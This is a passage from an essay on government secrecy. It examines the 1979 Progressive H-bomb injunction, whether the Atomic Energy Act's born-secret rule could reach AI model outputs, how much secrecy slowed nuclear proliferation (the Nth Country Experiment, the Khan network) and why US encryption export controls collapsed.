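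Goodale also doubted that the Atomic Energy Act covered publication. Its wording closely resembled the Espionage Act's, and in the Pentagon Papers case a trial judge had held that "communicate" in that law did not include "publish". Warren held instead that communicating Restricted Data included printing it in a magazine.

Warren was reluctant to issue the injunction. The Federation of American Scientists had urged an out-of-court settlement, and he offered to appoint five mediators who would report in ten days. The offer failed, and the injunction took effect. To his knowledge, it was the first of its kind in American history.

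### How the restraint collapsed

Secrecy made the case hard to defend. According to Lueders, the magazine's lawyers could not show the article to anyone without a security clearance. The defendants could not read some of the affidavits filed on their own behalf or attend some of the hearings. When Warren refused the magazine's request to lift the injunction, they could not read his opinion either. Justia's *1979 Western District of Wisconsin US Federal District Court Case Law* lists his second ruling under 15 June.

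Meanwhile, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, physicists at Argonne wrote to Senator John Glenn, identifying published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then set out the secret in a letter to Senator Charles Percy. The newspaper *Press Connection* published Hansen's letter, and several others threatened to do the same.

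The government gave up the case. The encyclopedia reports that the court of appeals vacated the injunction, and the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records that the appeal was dismissed on 1 October. By Lueders's count, the restraint had lasted six months and 19 days. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

Warren's order bound only the magazine, Morland, and their employees and agents. To stop Hansen's letter, the government would have needed another order against each newspaper that had a copy, issued before that newspaper went to press.

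### Did the suit do more harm than the article?

Critics of the suit argue that it confirmed and advertised the secret, and the evidence for confirmation is strong. The Argonne reviewers had been unable to tell whether Morland was right. The government then filed an affidavit in which the physicist Hans Bethe stated that the manuscript described the essential design and operation of thermonuclear weapons, and Warren quoted it in his public ruling. Anyone who read the ruling learned that a writer with almost no scientific training had got the main idea right, largely from open sources.

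Lueders reports that other journalists and amateurs worked out the idea after they heard about the suit. He takes this as further proof that it had never been much of a secret. But unlike Morland, they knew from the start that the search could succeed. Their success is better evidence that the suit drew attention to the secret than that the secret was worthless beforehand. It also doesn't show that any government benefited, and this case can't settle the larger question of whether nuclear secrecy delayed the spread of weapons.

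Defenders of the government's power can reply that the government never lost a ruling on the injunction. Warren granted the order and kept it in force, and the government withdrew because other people had published. No higher court ruled on whether he was right. As Mark and Scher point out, courts outside his district need not follow his ruling, but the born-secret provisions remain law until Congress or the Supreme Court decides otherwise.

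The government has rarely tested those provisions since. Mark and Scher describe the case of Ben-Ami Kadish, who was arrested in 2008 for passing documents to an Israeli agent, including some that contained Restricted Data on nuclear weapons. Prosecutors charged him with espionage but not under the Atomic Energy Act, which he had also plainly violated. Officials often avoid trials over leaks because the evidence can expose more secrets. The press also had reason to avoid a ruling in 1979, when Goodale advised against pushing the *Progressive* case to a final decision because he feared that courts would write the doctrine into law on such unsympathetic facts.

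### Could an AI model hold Restricted Data?

If the information's origin is irrelevant, the Act might also cover nuclear weapons information that an AI model produces. *AI “Born Secret”?*, by Zhang and Henderson, argues that a model that gives instructions for a nuclear weapon may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it pieced them together from public sources. For a hosted model, whose developer can filter its answers, they think perhaps only the answers would be secret. For an open-weight model, the weights themselves might be secret from the moment training encoded the information in them, at least if the public could retrieve it.

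They also think the government could easily argue that developers had "reason to believe" the information would cause harm, especially if those developers had publicly warned of nuclear risks. This would discourage companies from testing their models and publishing their concerns, because doing so would make them easier to prosecute.

Zhang and Henderson see a "high chance" of liability for answers built from public sources, which is more than the *Progressive* case supports. They rely on the mosaic argument, but Warren also found that parts of the article were not public. Officials had told the magazine before the suit that the article contained Restricted Data, whereas a developer may not know what its model can produce.

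Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that people create with a language model, as an extension of the user's own speech, but probably not the model's weights. An order forbidding certain answers from a model would restrict speech because of its content, so the government would have to show that the order was narrowly drawn and served a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think the government could sometimes show this. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

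Mark and Scher say that if officials instead required approval before a model's release, and courts treated the release as speech, the scheme would need clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, with the burden of proof on the government. The born-secret rule is a poor substitute because, although its definition is public, a developer without a clearance can't look up which facts are still secret. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and explain how developers should test for them.

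Other proposals would classify AI research itself. In the version Mark and Scher examine, Congress would authorise agencies to classify research that could help people build dangerous AI, including work done outside government. Unlike Restricted Data, this research would become secret only when an agency classified it. Officials would still have to separate dangerous methods from ordinary computer science, much as Congress in 1946 tried and failed to separate basic nuclear science from its technical uses.

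Mark and Scher favour such a scheme but expect courts to treat an order against publication as a prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional. The government would again have to show direct, immediate and irreparable damage. The hydrogen bomb's destructive power was not in doubt in 1979, but Mark and Scher, writing in September 2025, saw no comparable demonstration of destruction by AI. They also saw no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative risk, even one to human survival. Warren's approach would help the government because he gave so much weight to the size of the possible harm. A judge who applied Stewart's test strictly would also ask how certainly, and how soon, publishing a particular paper would cause that harm.

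## How much did secrecy slow the spread of nuclear weapons?

Judge Warren stopped Morland's article because he thought it might help a country get the hydrogen bomb sooner. How much sooner depends on what was holding that country back. To build a nuclear weapon, a government needs knowledge of how one works, people with the skill to build it, and fissile material (enriched uranium or plutonium). Secrecy mainly restricts the knowledge. By the late 1960s libraries held much of that knowledge, yet only five countries had tested a weapon.

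### How the knowledge got out

The most valuable secret of the wartime project was that a bomb could work at all, and the United States revealed it at Hiroshima. In a chapter of *Knowing Machines* written with Graham Spinardi, MacKenzie points out that French, German and Soviet physicists had been much less sure of success than their British and American colleagues. After the bombings, the Soviet Union turned a modest research effort into a top-priority programme, though fear of the West was also a motive. Later tests encouraged other countries in the same way. Britain's test in 1952 weakened the French belief that only a superpower could build a bomb, and China's in 1964 showed developing countries that they might build one too.

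In August 1945 the US government also published the Smyth Report, its official history of the Manhattan Project. Officials wanted an informed public debate and hoped to prevent lurid speculation, but the report alarmed the more cautious British government. The physicist Henry Smyth outlined the principle of one of the two wartime bomb designs and described in general terms how the project had produced its fissile material, but he left out the other design, which the United States had used at Nagasaki. Within a year, a high-school physics teacher in the Midwest had reportedly calculated the size of a bomb from Smyth's account.

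Soviet intelligence got much more from Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who worked in the British team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. He supplied a detailed diagram and description of the first American bomb. Soviet scientists were already working on their own design, but they decided that copying a proven one would be safer. With Fuchs's papers and the Smyth Report, they didn't need to pursue as many approaches at once as the Americans had. They still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Yuli Khariton, who led the bomb team, recalled that they had to repeat all the calculations and experiments.

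The philosopher Toby Ord, whose study Hatz summarises, sees the spying as a warning for AI developers. He argues that key ideas would leak even under security as strict as Los Alamos's, leaving rival teams close behind. The Soviet case supports his claim about leaks. But how close behind a rival stays depends on how much work remains once it has the ideas, and the Soviet Union still needed four years of work by a large new industry.

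Governments also deliberately shared nuclear knowledge. In the 1950s President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries, and the Soviet Union ran a similar programme. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), both programmes unintentionally spread the means to build weapons, because the knowledge and plants that produce nuclear energy can also serve a weapons programme.

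### The Nth Country Experiment

In spring 1964 Livermore, the second American nuclear weapons laboratory, began an experiment to test how far a country could get toward a bomb using only published material. Analysts called whichever state might get the bomb next the "Nth country." The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, has collected what the government has released about the experiment.

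Livermore chose two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They had to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" explosive yield, meaning that even a few such weapons would affect a small nation's foreign relations. They could read anything unclassified, use the laboratory's computers and get unclassified technical help. They could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions.

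Selden later described the method as going to the library, looking under every relevant subject and following up whatever they stumbled across. They had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and finished their draft report in December 1966, after three person-years of work. They had chosen the harder of the two wartime designs, partly because they found it a more appealing problem. Two Livermore reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, remarked that a government in a hurry might have preferred quick results.

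Nobody built the device, so whether it would have worked is a matter of opinion. Dobson recalled that after the final briefing James Frank, a veteran designer at Livermore, told the physicists it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. A State Department notice called the design workable. But Eby and Germain wrote that the laboratory's calculations differed from two of the physicists' numbers, and that the physicists' confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, finds no sign in the summary report that anyone except the young physicists expected the design to work as planned.

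Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, because the Department of Energy has blacked out most of the record. The physicists' own design was Restricted Data under the born-secret doctrine. The department has even withheld their bibliography of works that anyone could once find in a library. The National Security Archive has appealed some of the deletions, but it finds it hard to disagree that weapon designs deserve special protection.

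Even if Frank's verdict was right, the experiment doesn't show that any three physicists could have done the same. When someone at a briefing asked him whether they could, he suggested that they couldn't. Livermore selected its physicists strictly, and these three were in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in the subject. They also had more computing power than many governments could have provided in 1964. Still, the result makes it doubtful that the United States could have relied on classification to keep a capable state from reaching a plausible design.

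A country also needed more than a plausible design. A Livermore colleague estimated that the plants for producing plutonium would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. He called this the major expense of the weapon.

### Why copying took so long

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that documents are less useful to a new weapons programme than people suppose, because tacit knowledge, or practised skill, plays a crucial part. A programme that obtains the documents still has to develop the skill itself or learn it from people who have it.

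The first designers of nuclear weapons badly underestimated the work. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised a friend not to join Los Alamos because he thought putting a bomb together would be easy once the project had enough plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later, Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had not foreseen.

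MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories. Many designers said calculations were never enough without judgement, which they had gained by working beside experienced colleagues and seeing test results. The same problem arose in the factories, where "documentation has never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication", according to one account from the laboratories. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in a CIA journal, Dennis estimates that an excellent astrophysicist needs about ten years to become a good weapons designer, and says the United States had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War.

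The history of later programmes is the third part of their case. The dates below come from MacKenzie and Spinardi.

| Country | Programme began | First test | Years | Known help with the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | British scientists took part |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Stolen plans |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Staff who had worked at Los Alamos |
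| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Some data that Soviet advisers left behind |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Uncertain |

Britain's nuclear programme had a better start than any other that followed the American one. More than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the American effort. In 1944 British planners expected an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people. By 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons.

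Pakistan seems to have received even more detailed instructions. US officials have said that China gave it the complete design of a bomb that China had already tested, and that the Pakistanis still needed several years to master it. One official said that having a cookbook design "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". According to press reports that Dennis cites, in 1982 China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs. If those reports are right, Pakistan was short of skill even with a design and some material.

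If tacit knowledge matters this much, a government should worry about experts who move abroad at least as much as about documents that leak. Dennis gives the example of Iran, which appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers how to make specialised components. The United States had set up programmes to stop such scientists from selling their skills, but they seem not to have stopped this one. Skills can also fade with disuse, and MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that if everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons for two generations, later designers would have to reinvent them. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) counts the loss of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

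### Was skill really what held them back?

The national programmes in the table had to produce fissile material as well as design a weapon. Their length may therefore reflect the time needed to build reactors and enrichment plants, and be a poor measure of the time needed to learn to make a bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi raise this objection themselves, and add that governments pursued the bomb with different urgency and resources. They conclude that nobody can say how many months or years design work takes.

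Livermore is the one case that avoids the problem, because it could draw on American stocks of material. It opened in 1952 with access to everything Los Alamos had written down, and its first two tests failed. The tower that held the device was still standing after one of them. But Livermore had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos, so its failures are better evidence of the risk of trying something new than of the difficulty of following instructions.

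Some evidence suggests that unwritten skill was not so hard to acquire. When MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in the 1990s, every foreign programme's first test seemed to have succeeded. North Korea later broke this pattern when its first explosion was much smaller than it had told China to expect. Many of the designers who stressed judgement had spent their careers on advanced weapons, where small errors matter more than in crude ones. Some also wanted to prevent a ban on nuclear testing, so they had a motive to say that calculations weren't enough.

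Tacit knowledge can also become unnecessary as manufacturers build it into machines. In Dennis's example from biology, laboratories once depended on a technician with "golden hands" to copy DNA with the polymerase chain reaction, but now they buy a machine. Countries that want a nuclear weapon can likewise buy computers and equipment that the first programmes had to build.

Iraq had money, trained scientists and a good collection of published research when it tried to build a nuclear weapon, and companies in Europe, America and Japan sold it much of the equipment it wanted. After about fifteen years it had produced several primitive designs but no weapon. Inspectors who dismantled the programme after the 1991 Gulf War found that a shortage of skilled people had held it back. Israel had also bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, which may have destroyed the intended source of plutonium and left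 Iraq with the harder job of enriching uranium. Iraq lacked both skilled people and fissile material, so its case doesn't show which shortage mattered more.

Dennis's conclusion fits this mixed record best. He thinks a lack of tacit knowledge will make a programme fail more often, cost more and take longer, but won't stop a determined state with money and a civilian nuclear industry.

Tacit knowledge may matter less for the hydrogen bomb. Of the four countries known to have followed the United States from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb, three did so faster than the Americans had, and the designers seemed more confident that written knowledge was enough. This gives Warren's ruling some support. A published idea about the hydrogen bomb might have been more useful to a country that already had the atomic bomb than the same amount of information would be to a beginner.

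### Why fissile material remained the bottleneck

A country can't make a nuclear weapon from uranium as it comes out of the ground. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is the kind that a bomb needs, and it is chemically almost identical to the rest. Enrichment plants separate the two by their slight difference in weight, repeating the process many times. The alternative is plutonium, which a reprocessing plant has to extract from a reactor's spent fuel.

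These plants are large and expensive, and the work can occupy much of a country's industry. China's programme involved several hundred thousand people, including tens of thousands of peasants the government trained to find and refine uranium. Even the United States, after a year of operating its enrichment plants, had enough uranium for only one bomb and could not have built another of that type before January 1946.

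Material is also easier to control than information. Anyone with a leaked paper can copy it, but somebody has to produce or steal every kilogram of plutonium. Inspectors can count it, and a government that wants to stop a rival can block equipment sales, seize parts in transit or bomb the plant, as Israel did.

Secrecy still mattered, because a country that knew how to build a good enrichment plant was much closer to having the material for a bomb. Shevlane and Dafoe used uranium enrichment as their example of research that deserved secrecy. They had good reason to worry about the gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas at high speed to separate the heavier kind from the lighter. Centrifuge plants use much less electricity than the older American enrichment plants and are easier to hide. Unlike a stolen bomb design, a stolen centrifuge design could therefore help a country overcome the material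 bottleneck.

### The Khan network

In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a European consortium that enriched uranium for nuclear power stations. According to Carnegie Council's *Shopping for Bombs* (2006), he masterminded the theft of centrifuge designs that allowed Pakistan to build its arsenal.

Even with the designs, Pakistan still needed special metals, precise machining and large numbers of parts to build a working plant, and it bought many of them from European companies. Export control lists at the time often left out individual parts and materials that a buyer could later assemble, so suppliers could sell some of them legally.

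Khan later used what he had learned as a buyer to supply Iran, North Korea and Libya through his network. Laufer (2005), who compiled a chronology of its activities, thinks there may have been other customers and warns that nobody outside the network knows everything Khan did or when.

Libya placed the most ambitious order. According to *AQ Khan Redux?*, from the British defence institute RUSI, Khan agreed to supply a complete plant with 10,000 centrifuges, for which he had to buy or make about a million parts. A factory in Malaysia machined many of them, and the network shipped goods through Dubai. Dawn's *Khan network supplied n parts made in Europe Southeast Asia* reports that investigators identified roughly half a dozen main workshops, each chosen for its ability to make a particular component. Another supplier, in South Africa, built a system to run an array of 1,000 centrifuges.

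Dividing the work among several countries let the network avoid the controls of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their rules. But the size of the Libyan order made the network easier to find. The Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology* says that Khan's network "overreached" and that the CIA penetrated the Malaysian company. In October 2003 American and Italian authorities had the Malaysian factory's fourth shipment, a cargo of centrifuge parts, taken off the German-owned ship *BBC China* at the Italian port of Taranto.

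That December the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, announced he was giving up his nuclear weapons programme. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION*, Libyan officials handed over centrifuge designs and plans for a nuclear bomb, still in plastic bags from an Islamabad dry cleaner.

Five months before the seizure, the United States set up the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which countries cooperate to intercept shipments of weapons and related goods. RUSI's *The nuclear black market* counts 11 interceptions by mid-2005. But some of Khan's associates seem to have escaped the police, according to a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies that the Independent Institute reviewed.

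### Why Libya got so little from it

By 2003 Libya had centrifuge parts, some nearly complete centrifuges, processed uranium to feed them and plans for a bomb, but no working weapons programme. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used what Khan was selling. Gaddafi often bought advanced Western weapons that his forces could not operate, and he would have depended on his supplier for every skill needed to build a bomb.

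The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reported, however, that the plant, once assembled, could have produced enough uranium for several bombs a year. That estimate assumes that somebody could have assembled the plant and kept it running, which Dennis doubts. Gaddafi gave up before the deliveries were complete, so Libya never tested that assumption.

The other buyers could do more with what they bought. Iran built a large enrichment plant at Natanz, where a British inspector recognised technology from Urenco, according to openDemocracy. North Korea's first bomb test, in 2006, didn't depend on Khan's centrifuges because the bomb used plutonium from the country's own reactor. The study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies left it unclear whether either country also received the bomb plans that Libya had.

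These differences suggest that Khan's help was most useful to countries that already had engineers and industry. A terrorist group would have little use for a centrifuge design. Melissa Fleming, a spokeswoman for the International Atomic Energy Agency, told RFE/RL that using one would take a state, a major industrial base and large numbers of scientists. She was more worried about a group that obtained both the bomb plans and nuclear material that somebody else had produced.

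Keeping bomb designs secret therefore matters more when governments guard fissile material badly. MacKenzie and Spinardi raised this concern in the 1990s, after alarming reports about security in the former Soviet Union. Selden came to think that a terrorist group with technical skill and plenty of money could build a weapon. The political scientist John Mueller doubts that such groups are interested enough to try. He notes that al-Qaeda reportedly set aside only $2,000 to $4,000 for research on weapons of mass destruction, most of it for chemical weapons.

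### How long was the delay?

Secrecy probably delays the spread of basic science by only months. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a Department of Energy guide for officials who classify information, concludes that if Germany had hidden the discovery of fission in 1938, other countries would probably have found it within a few months, because laboratories in Paris and Berkeley were so close to it. In spring 1939, scientists in France, America and the Soviet Union estimated the number of neutrons per fission within weeks of one another, so the French could not have kept their estimate secret for long even if they had accepted Szilard's plan.

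The delay was probably longer for engineering, but no one has measured it. The Soviet Union took four years to build a bomb with stolen plans, and there is no way to know how long it would have taken without them. Khan's theft must have saved Pakistan a good deal of work on centrifuges, since it could start with machines that European engineers had already developed. But no one can say how many years the theft saved without knowing how quickly Pakistan's own engineers would have solved the same problems.

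Secrecy also delayed British and American scientists, whom the United States had no wish to stop. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended cooperation with Britain, and British scientists had to repeat experiments whose results they had left behind at Los Alamos. A 1946 report on American wartime science concluded that secrecy "merely slowed down our own production and decreased our time advantage", because enemy scientists often found the same techniques independently. According to the Department of Energy guide, classified laboratories also had trouble recruiting the best scientists, and fewer experts could check their work. By contrast, the United States reportedly increased its lead in microwave electronics and computing after it released its wartime research in 1946.

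In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. At the end of that decade there were about eight, including Israel and South Africa, which had not openly tested a weapon. The difference cannot all be credited to secrecy, because Kennedy was warning about a possibility and may have overestimated how many governments wanted the bomb.

Treaties, alliances and export controls also discouraged governments from building nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and countries that joined it as non-nuclear states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan had the scientists and industry to build them but relied on an American promise of protection. Supplier countries also restricted sales of enrichment and reprocessing equipment. All of this happened while bomb designs were classified, so no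 comparable group of countries faced the same treaties and alliances but could freely read the designs. South Africa had built a weapon by 1979 and later dismantled its arsenal for reasons other than a lack of knowledge.

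## Why did export controls on encryption collapse?

Unlike nuclear weapons, which require fissile material, encryption requires no scarce material that a government could control. Someone who understands a published method needs only a computer to write a program that uses it, and anyone can copy the program. Even so, the US government used export law to restrict encryption products until January 2000.

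The government used export controls so that it could keep reading foreign communications. According to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of the National Academies' report on cryptography policy, officials hoped to delay the spread of strong encryption and to learn what companies were building, since firms had to show them their products when seeking a licence. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would be able to read less foreign traffic in the long run, so it is fairer to judge the policy by how much it delayed the spread of strong encryption than by whether it prevented it.

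### Short keys for the mass market

Until 1983 every encryption product was on the Munitions List and needed an individual State Department licence. Approval could take weeks or months, and the exporter had to name the final customer, which software companies often couldn't do because they sold through resellers. Officials could also refuse a licence without considering whether the buyer could get something similar elsewhere.

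The government gradually made exceptions, such as for banking products and programs that only checked a user's identity. In 1992 the software industry won an exception for mass-market programs, which could move to the Commerce Department's more lenient list if they used either of two approved encryption methods with keys of no more than 40 bits and prevented users from changing the encryption. The State Department and the NSA also claimed control over software that had no encryption but was designed to let buyers add their own.

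A key is a string of binary digits, or bits. An attacker who doesn't have it can try every possible string, which is called a brute-force search. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and each added bit doubles the number. A 56-bit key therefore has 65,536 (2¹⁶) times as many values.

In 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, broke a 40-bit key in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. In January 1996 an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) broke one in the same time with a single $83,000 computer. The computer tested about 830,000 keys a second, so it could have tried every 40-bit key in 15 days, but trying every 56-bit key would have taken roughly 2,750 years.

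The government's own Data Encryption Standard, DES, used 56-bit keys, and officials maintained that breaking one message would take months on a computer network costing millions of dollars. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF, a non-profit that campaigns for civil liberties online, built a machine to prove them wrong. It connected an ordinary personal computer to a large array of custom chips, for less than $250,000. In July 1998 the machine found a DES key in 56 hours, testing 88 billion keys a second. (The chip company Rambus' *DES Key Search* gives a slightly higher rate, over 92 billion.)

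In 56 hours, a machine testing 88 billion keys a second tries about 17.7 quadrillion keys, a quarter of the 72 quadrillion possible. EFF was somewhat lucky, because a search has to cover half the keys on average. The table shows how long the same machine would need to try every key of a given length.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12.5 seconds |
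| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 6.6 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁰ years |

The 1992 exception also limited the public keys that two computers use to agree on a secret key, generally to 512 bits. These lengths aren't comparable with the ones in the table, because an attacker breaks a public key by solving a mathematical problem, such as factoring a large number. Diffie and Landau equate a 64-bit secret key with a public key of about 650 bits, so a 512-bit public key was weaker than a 64-bit secret key.

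They also explain why even 40-bit encryption could not have pleased the NSA. Interception equipment must record or discard each message within a fraction of a second. If many people had used weak encryption, the agency could have broken any given message but would have had trouble identifying which ones were worth breaking.

### PGP and the printed book

In June 1991, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, appeared on Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer new to cryptography, wrote it. PGP combined several popular techniques and used keys far longer than the export rules allowed.

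The US Customs Service opened a criminal investigation (Franceschi-Bicchierai, *From PGP to Mythos*, 2026), and a federal grand jury in San Jose looked into the case for more than a year. Zimmermann maintained throughout that he had not put PGP on the internet (IEEE, *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation*, 1996). On 11 January 1996 the prosecutor, William Keane, announced that he was dropping the case.

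By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could easily read, so anyone abroad who bought it could turn it back into a working program. The government did not challenge its publication, and Diffie and Landau suggest that the book explains why the case ended. That is plausible, but Keane gave no reason for his decision. Zimmermann's denial may also have mattered, because prosecutors would have had to prove who exported the program.

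Keane said that neither the law nor the policy had changed. A message to the Cypherpunks mailing list, *Re: Zimmermann case is dropped* (1996), quotes him warning against "concluding the Internet is now free for export". Two years later, EFF still published the design of its DES-cracking machine only on paper, because posting it online might have been a crime.

### From the Munitions List to an email notice

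The government had meanwhile offered industry stronger encryption on the condition that officials could read the encrypted data. In 1993 it proposed a system called Clipper, which had 80-bit keys and built-in government access through key escrow, meaning that federal agencies would hold copies of the keys. Few people bought the system.

In 1996 a National Research Council panel concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm, and that companies should be able to export 56-bit DES easily. Thirteen of the panel's sixteen experts had security clearances, and it included so many former officials that opponents of the export controls had expected it to support the controls. The panel did not recommend abolishing them. Keeping some of the controls would, according to its report, "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adjust.

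On 15 November 1996 President Bill Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Control List. The same order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton 1996), removed much of the expected benefit to exporters by letting officials refuse a licence even when similar foreign products were available, and by giving the Justice Department a vote on applications. An accompanying memorandum, *Encryption Export Policy* (White House 1996), directed officials to treat source code as a product because of what it could do, regardless of the information it conveyed. Posting code online would count as exporting it unless the person took precautions against foreign downloads. The new rule appeared in the Federal Register (1996) on 30 December. The State Department staff who had handled encryption moved to Commerce with it.

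In 1997 and 1998 the government let companies export 56-bit products fairly freely if they promised to develop "key recovery", which was largely key escrow under a new name. It relaxed the rules for 56-bit products further in September 1998, two months after EFF, a small non-profit, had shown that it could break them. By then customers wanted 128-bit keys, which cost no more to use.

In 1999 a bill to loosen the controls passed all five House committees with jurisdiction over it. Before the full House could vote, the administration announced that it would make similar changes by regulation. Diffie and Landau point out that acting by regulation let the administration keep control it would have lost under a new law.

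*Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), a rule issued by the Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS), took effect on 14 January 2000. It allowed companies to export encryption of any key length to private users abroad. Most new products needed a technical review first, but the exporter could ship after 30 days unless the bureau objected. Companies could also export widely sold retail products to foreign governments. People who published source code freely online only had to email the bureau the web address or a copy of the code.

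The government gave up control of the mass market but kept some other controls. Companies still needed a licence to sell non-retail products to foreign governments, and restrictions on seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism did not change. The retail category also excluded products for protecting large communications networks, which Diffie and Landau describe as the main target of American interception. Later that year, after the European Union had freed its own trade, the government removed more restrictions on exports to the EU and eight other countries in another set of the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items*.

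### Why the government gave way

Because strong encryption was easy to copy, the government could not keep it from determined people. But the controls lasted more than eight years after PGP appeared on Usenet, so easy copying doesn't explain when they fell. They lasted because they still worked on companies. A large software maker could not hide from the Commerce Department, and a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Most customers also wanted encryption built into the programs they already used, rather than a separate program from the internet.

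Open-source software weakened export controls on encryption in the later 1990s. Programmers around the world wrote it together, so officials often had no single manufacturer to license. If an American operating system was exported without encryption, foreign programmers could add it.

Critics of the controls also pointed to foreign suppliers. The company Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 American and foreign encryption products by March 1996. But it had copies of fewer than a tenth of them, and when the National Research Council's panel read brochures and manuals for some of the foreign products, it found serious flaws in the products. One British product accepted a key of a single character. The panel had no reason to think American products of this kind were better on average, but the Commerce Department and the NSA had found no foreign general-purpose software with encryption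 built in. In 1996, foreign competition was therefore more of a threat to future sales than a source of good substitutes.

Commercial demand probably did the most to end the controls. As trade moved onto the internet, ordinary businesses needed encryption. American companies that sold it feared losing those customers, and members of Congress supported the companies. Vice President Al Gore, who announced the change in September 1999, was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support.

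The other pressures seem to have been secondary. Diffie and Landau saw no immediate effect from the National Research Council's report, and its main recommendation on key length was out of date within about two years. The lawsuits mattered more. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the mathematician Daniel Bernstein had a free-speech right to publish his code, and the new rule helped the government end the case before it reached the Supreme Court.

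Support inside the government had also weakened. Officials had publicly defended the controls by talking about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles. The police wanted to read particular suspects' messages under court orders, while the intelligence agencies wanted to collect foreign traffic in bulk, and the officials' proposals came to suit the police better. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial software, but companies had little reason to make it secure if they couldn't export it.

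### What the controls achieved, and who paid

Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, judge that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. The National Research Council's panel agreed that the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide. It also noted that few people in the United States used encryption, although it was legal there, so lack of interest probably caused some of the delay abroad. Major powers made their own encryption, so the controls mainly affected smaller governments, companies and individuals who relied on what they could buy.

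Export controls also weakened the encryption that Americans used. Netscape sold a web browser with 128-bit encryption in American shops, but the version it offered online had to be weak enough to export. More Americans used the online version because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped its Windows NT 4 operating system worldwide with 40-bit encryption. American customers could replace it with something stronger, but the panel expected that many would not.

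Weak encryption also left legitimate users open to theft. The panel heard about a break-in at a multinational company's customer-support site in China, where the intruders apparently copied computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but export restrictions had made that difficult because a Chinese company owned the site.

In *The sins of the 90s* (2024), a post on the cr.yp.to blog, Bernstein argues that the controls contributed to attacks. He writes that 95 per cent of connections using SSL, the main system for securing websites, were limited to 512-bit keys in the late 1990s. But his own evidence leaves the size of the harm uncertain. Amazon's revenue grew from about $16 million in 1996 to $1.64 billion in 1999, while the controls were in force, and attackers could exploit many other flaws more easily than break a 512-bit key.

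The panel accepted that the controls had helped American intelligence, but concluded that relaxing them was worth the risk to intelligence gathering. Defenders of the controls could reply that the benefits were secret, but the panel's thirteen cleared members could see classified material.

Some of the harm from export controls came much later. Software makers had built "export-grade" modes into SSL so that websites could communicate with browsers limited to short keys. Many websites still supported these modes after the rules changed, and in 2015 researchers disclosed two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that exploited them. In both, an attacker positioned between a browser and a website altered their opening messages to make them use a 512-bit key, even though both could handle a stronger one. The attacker could then break the key and read the traffic.

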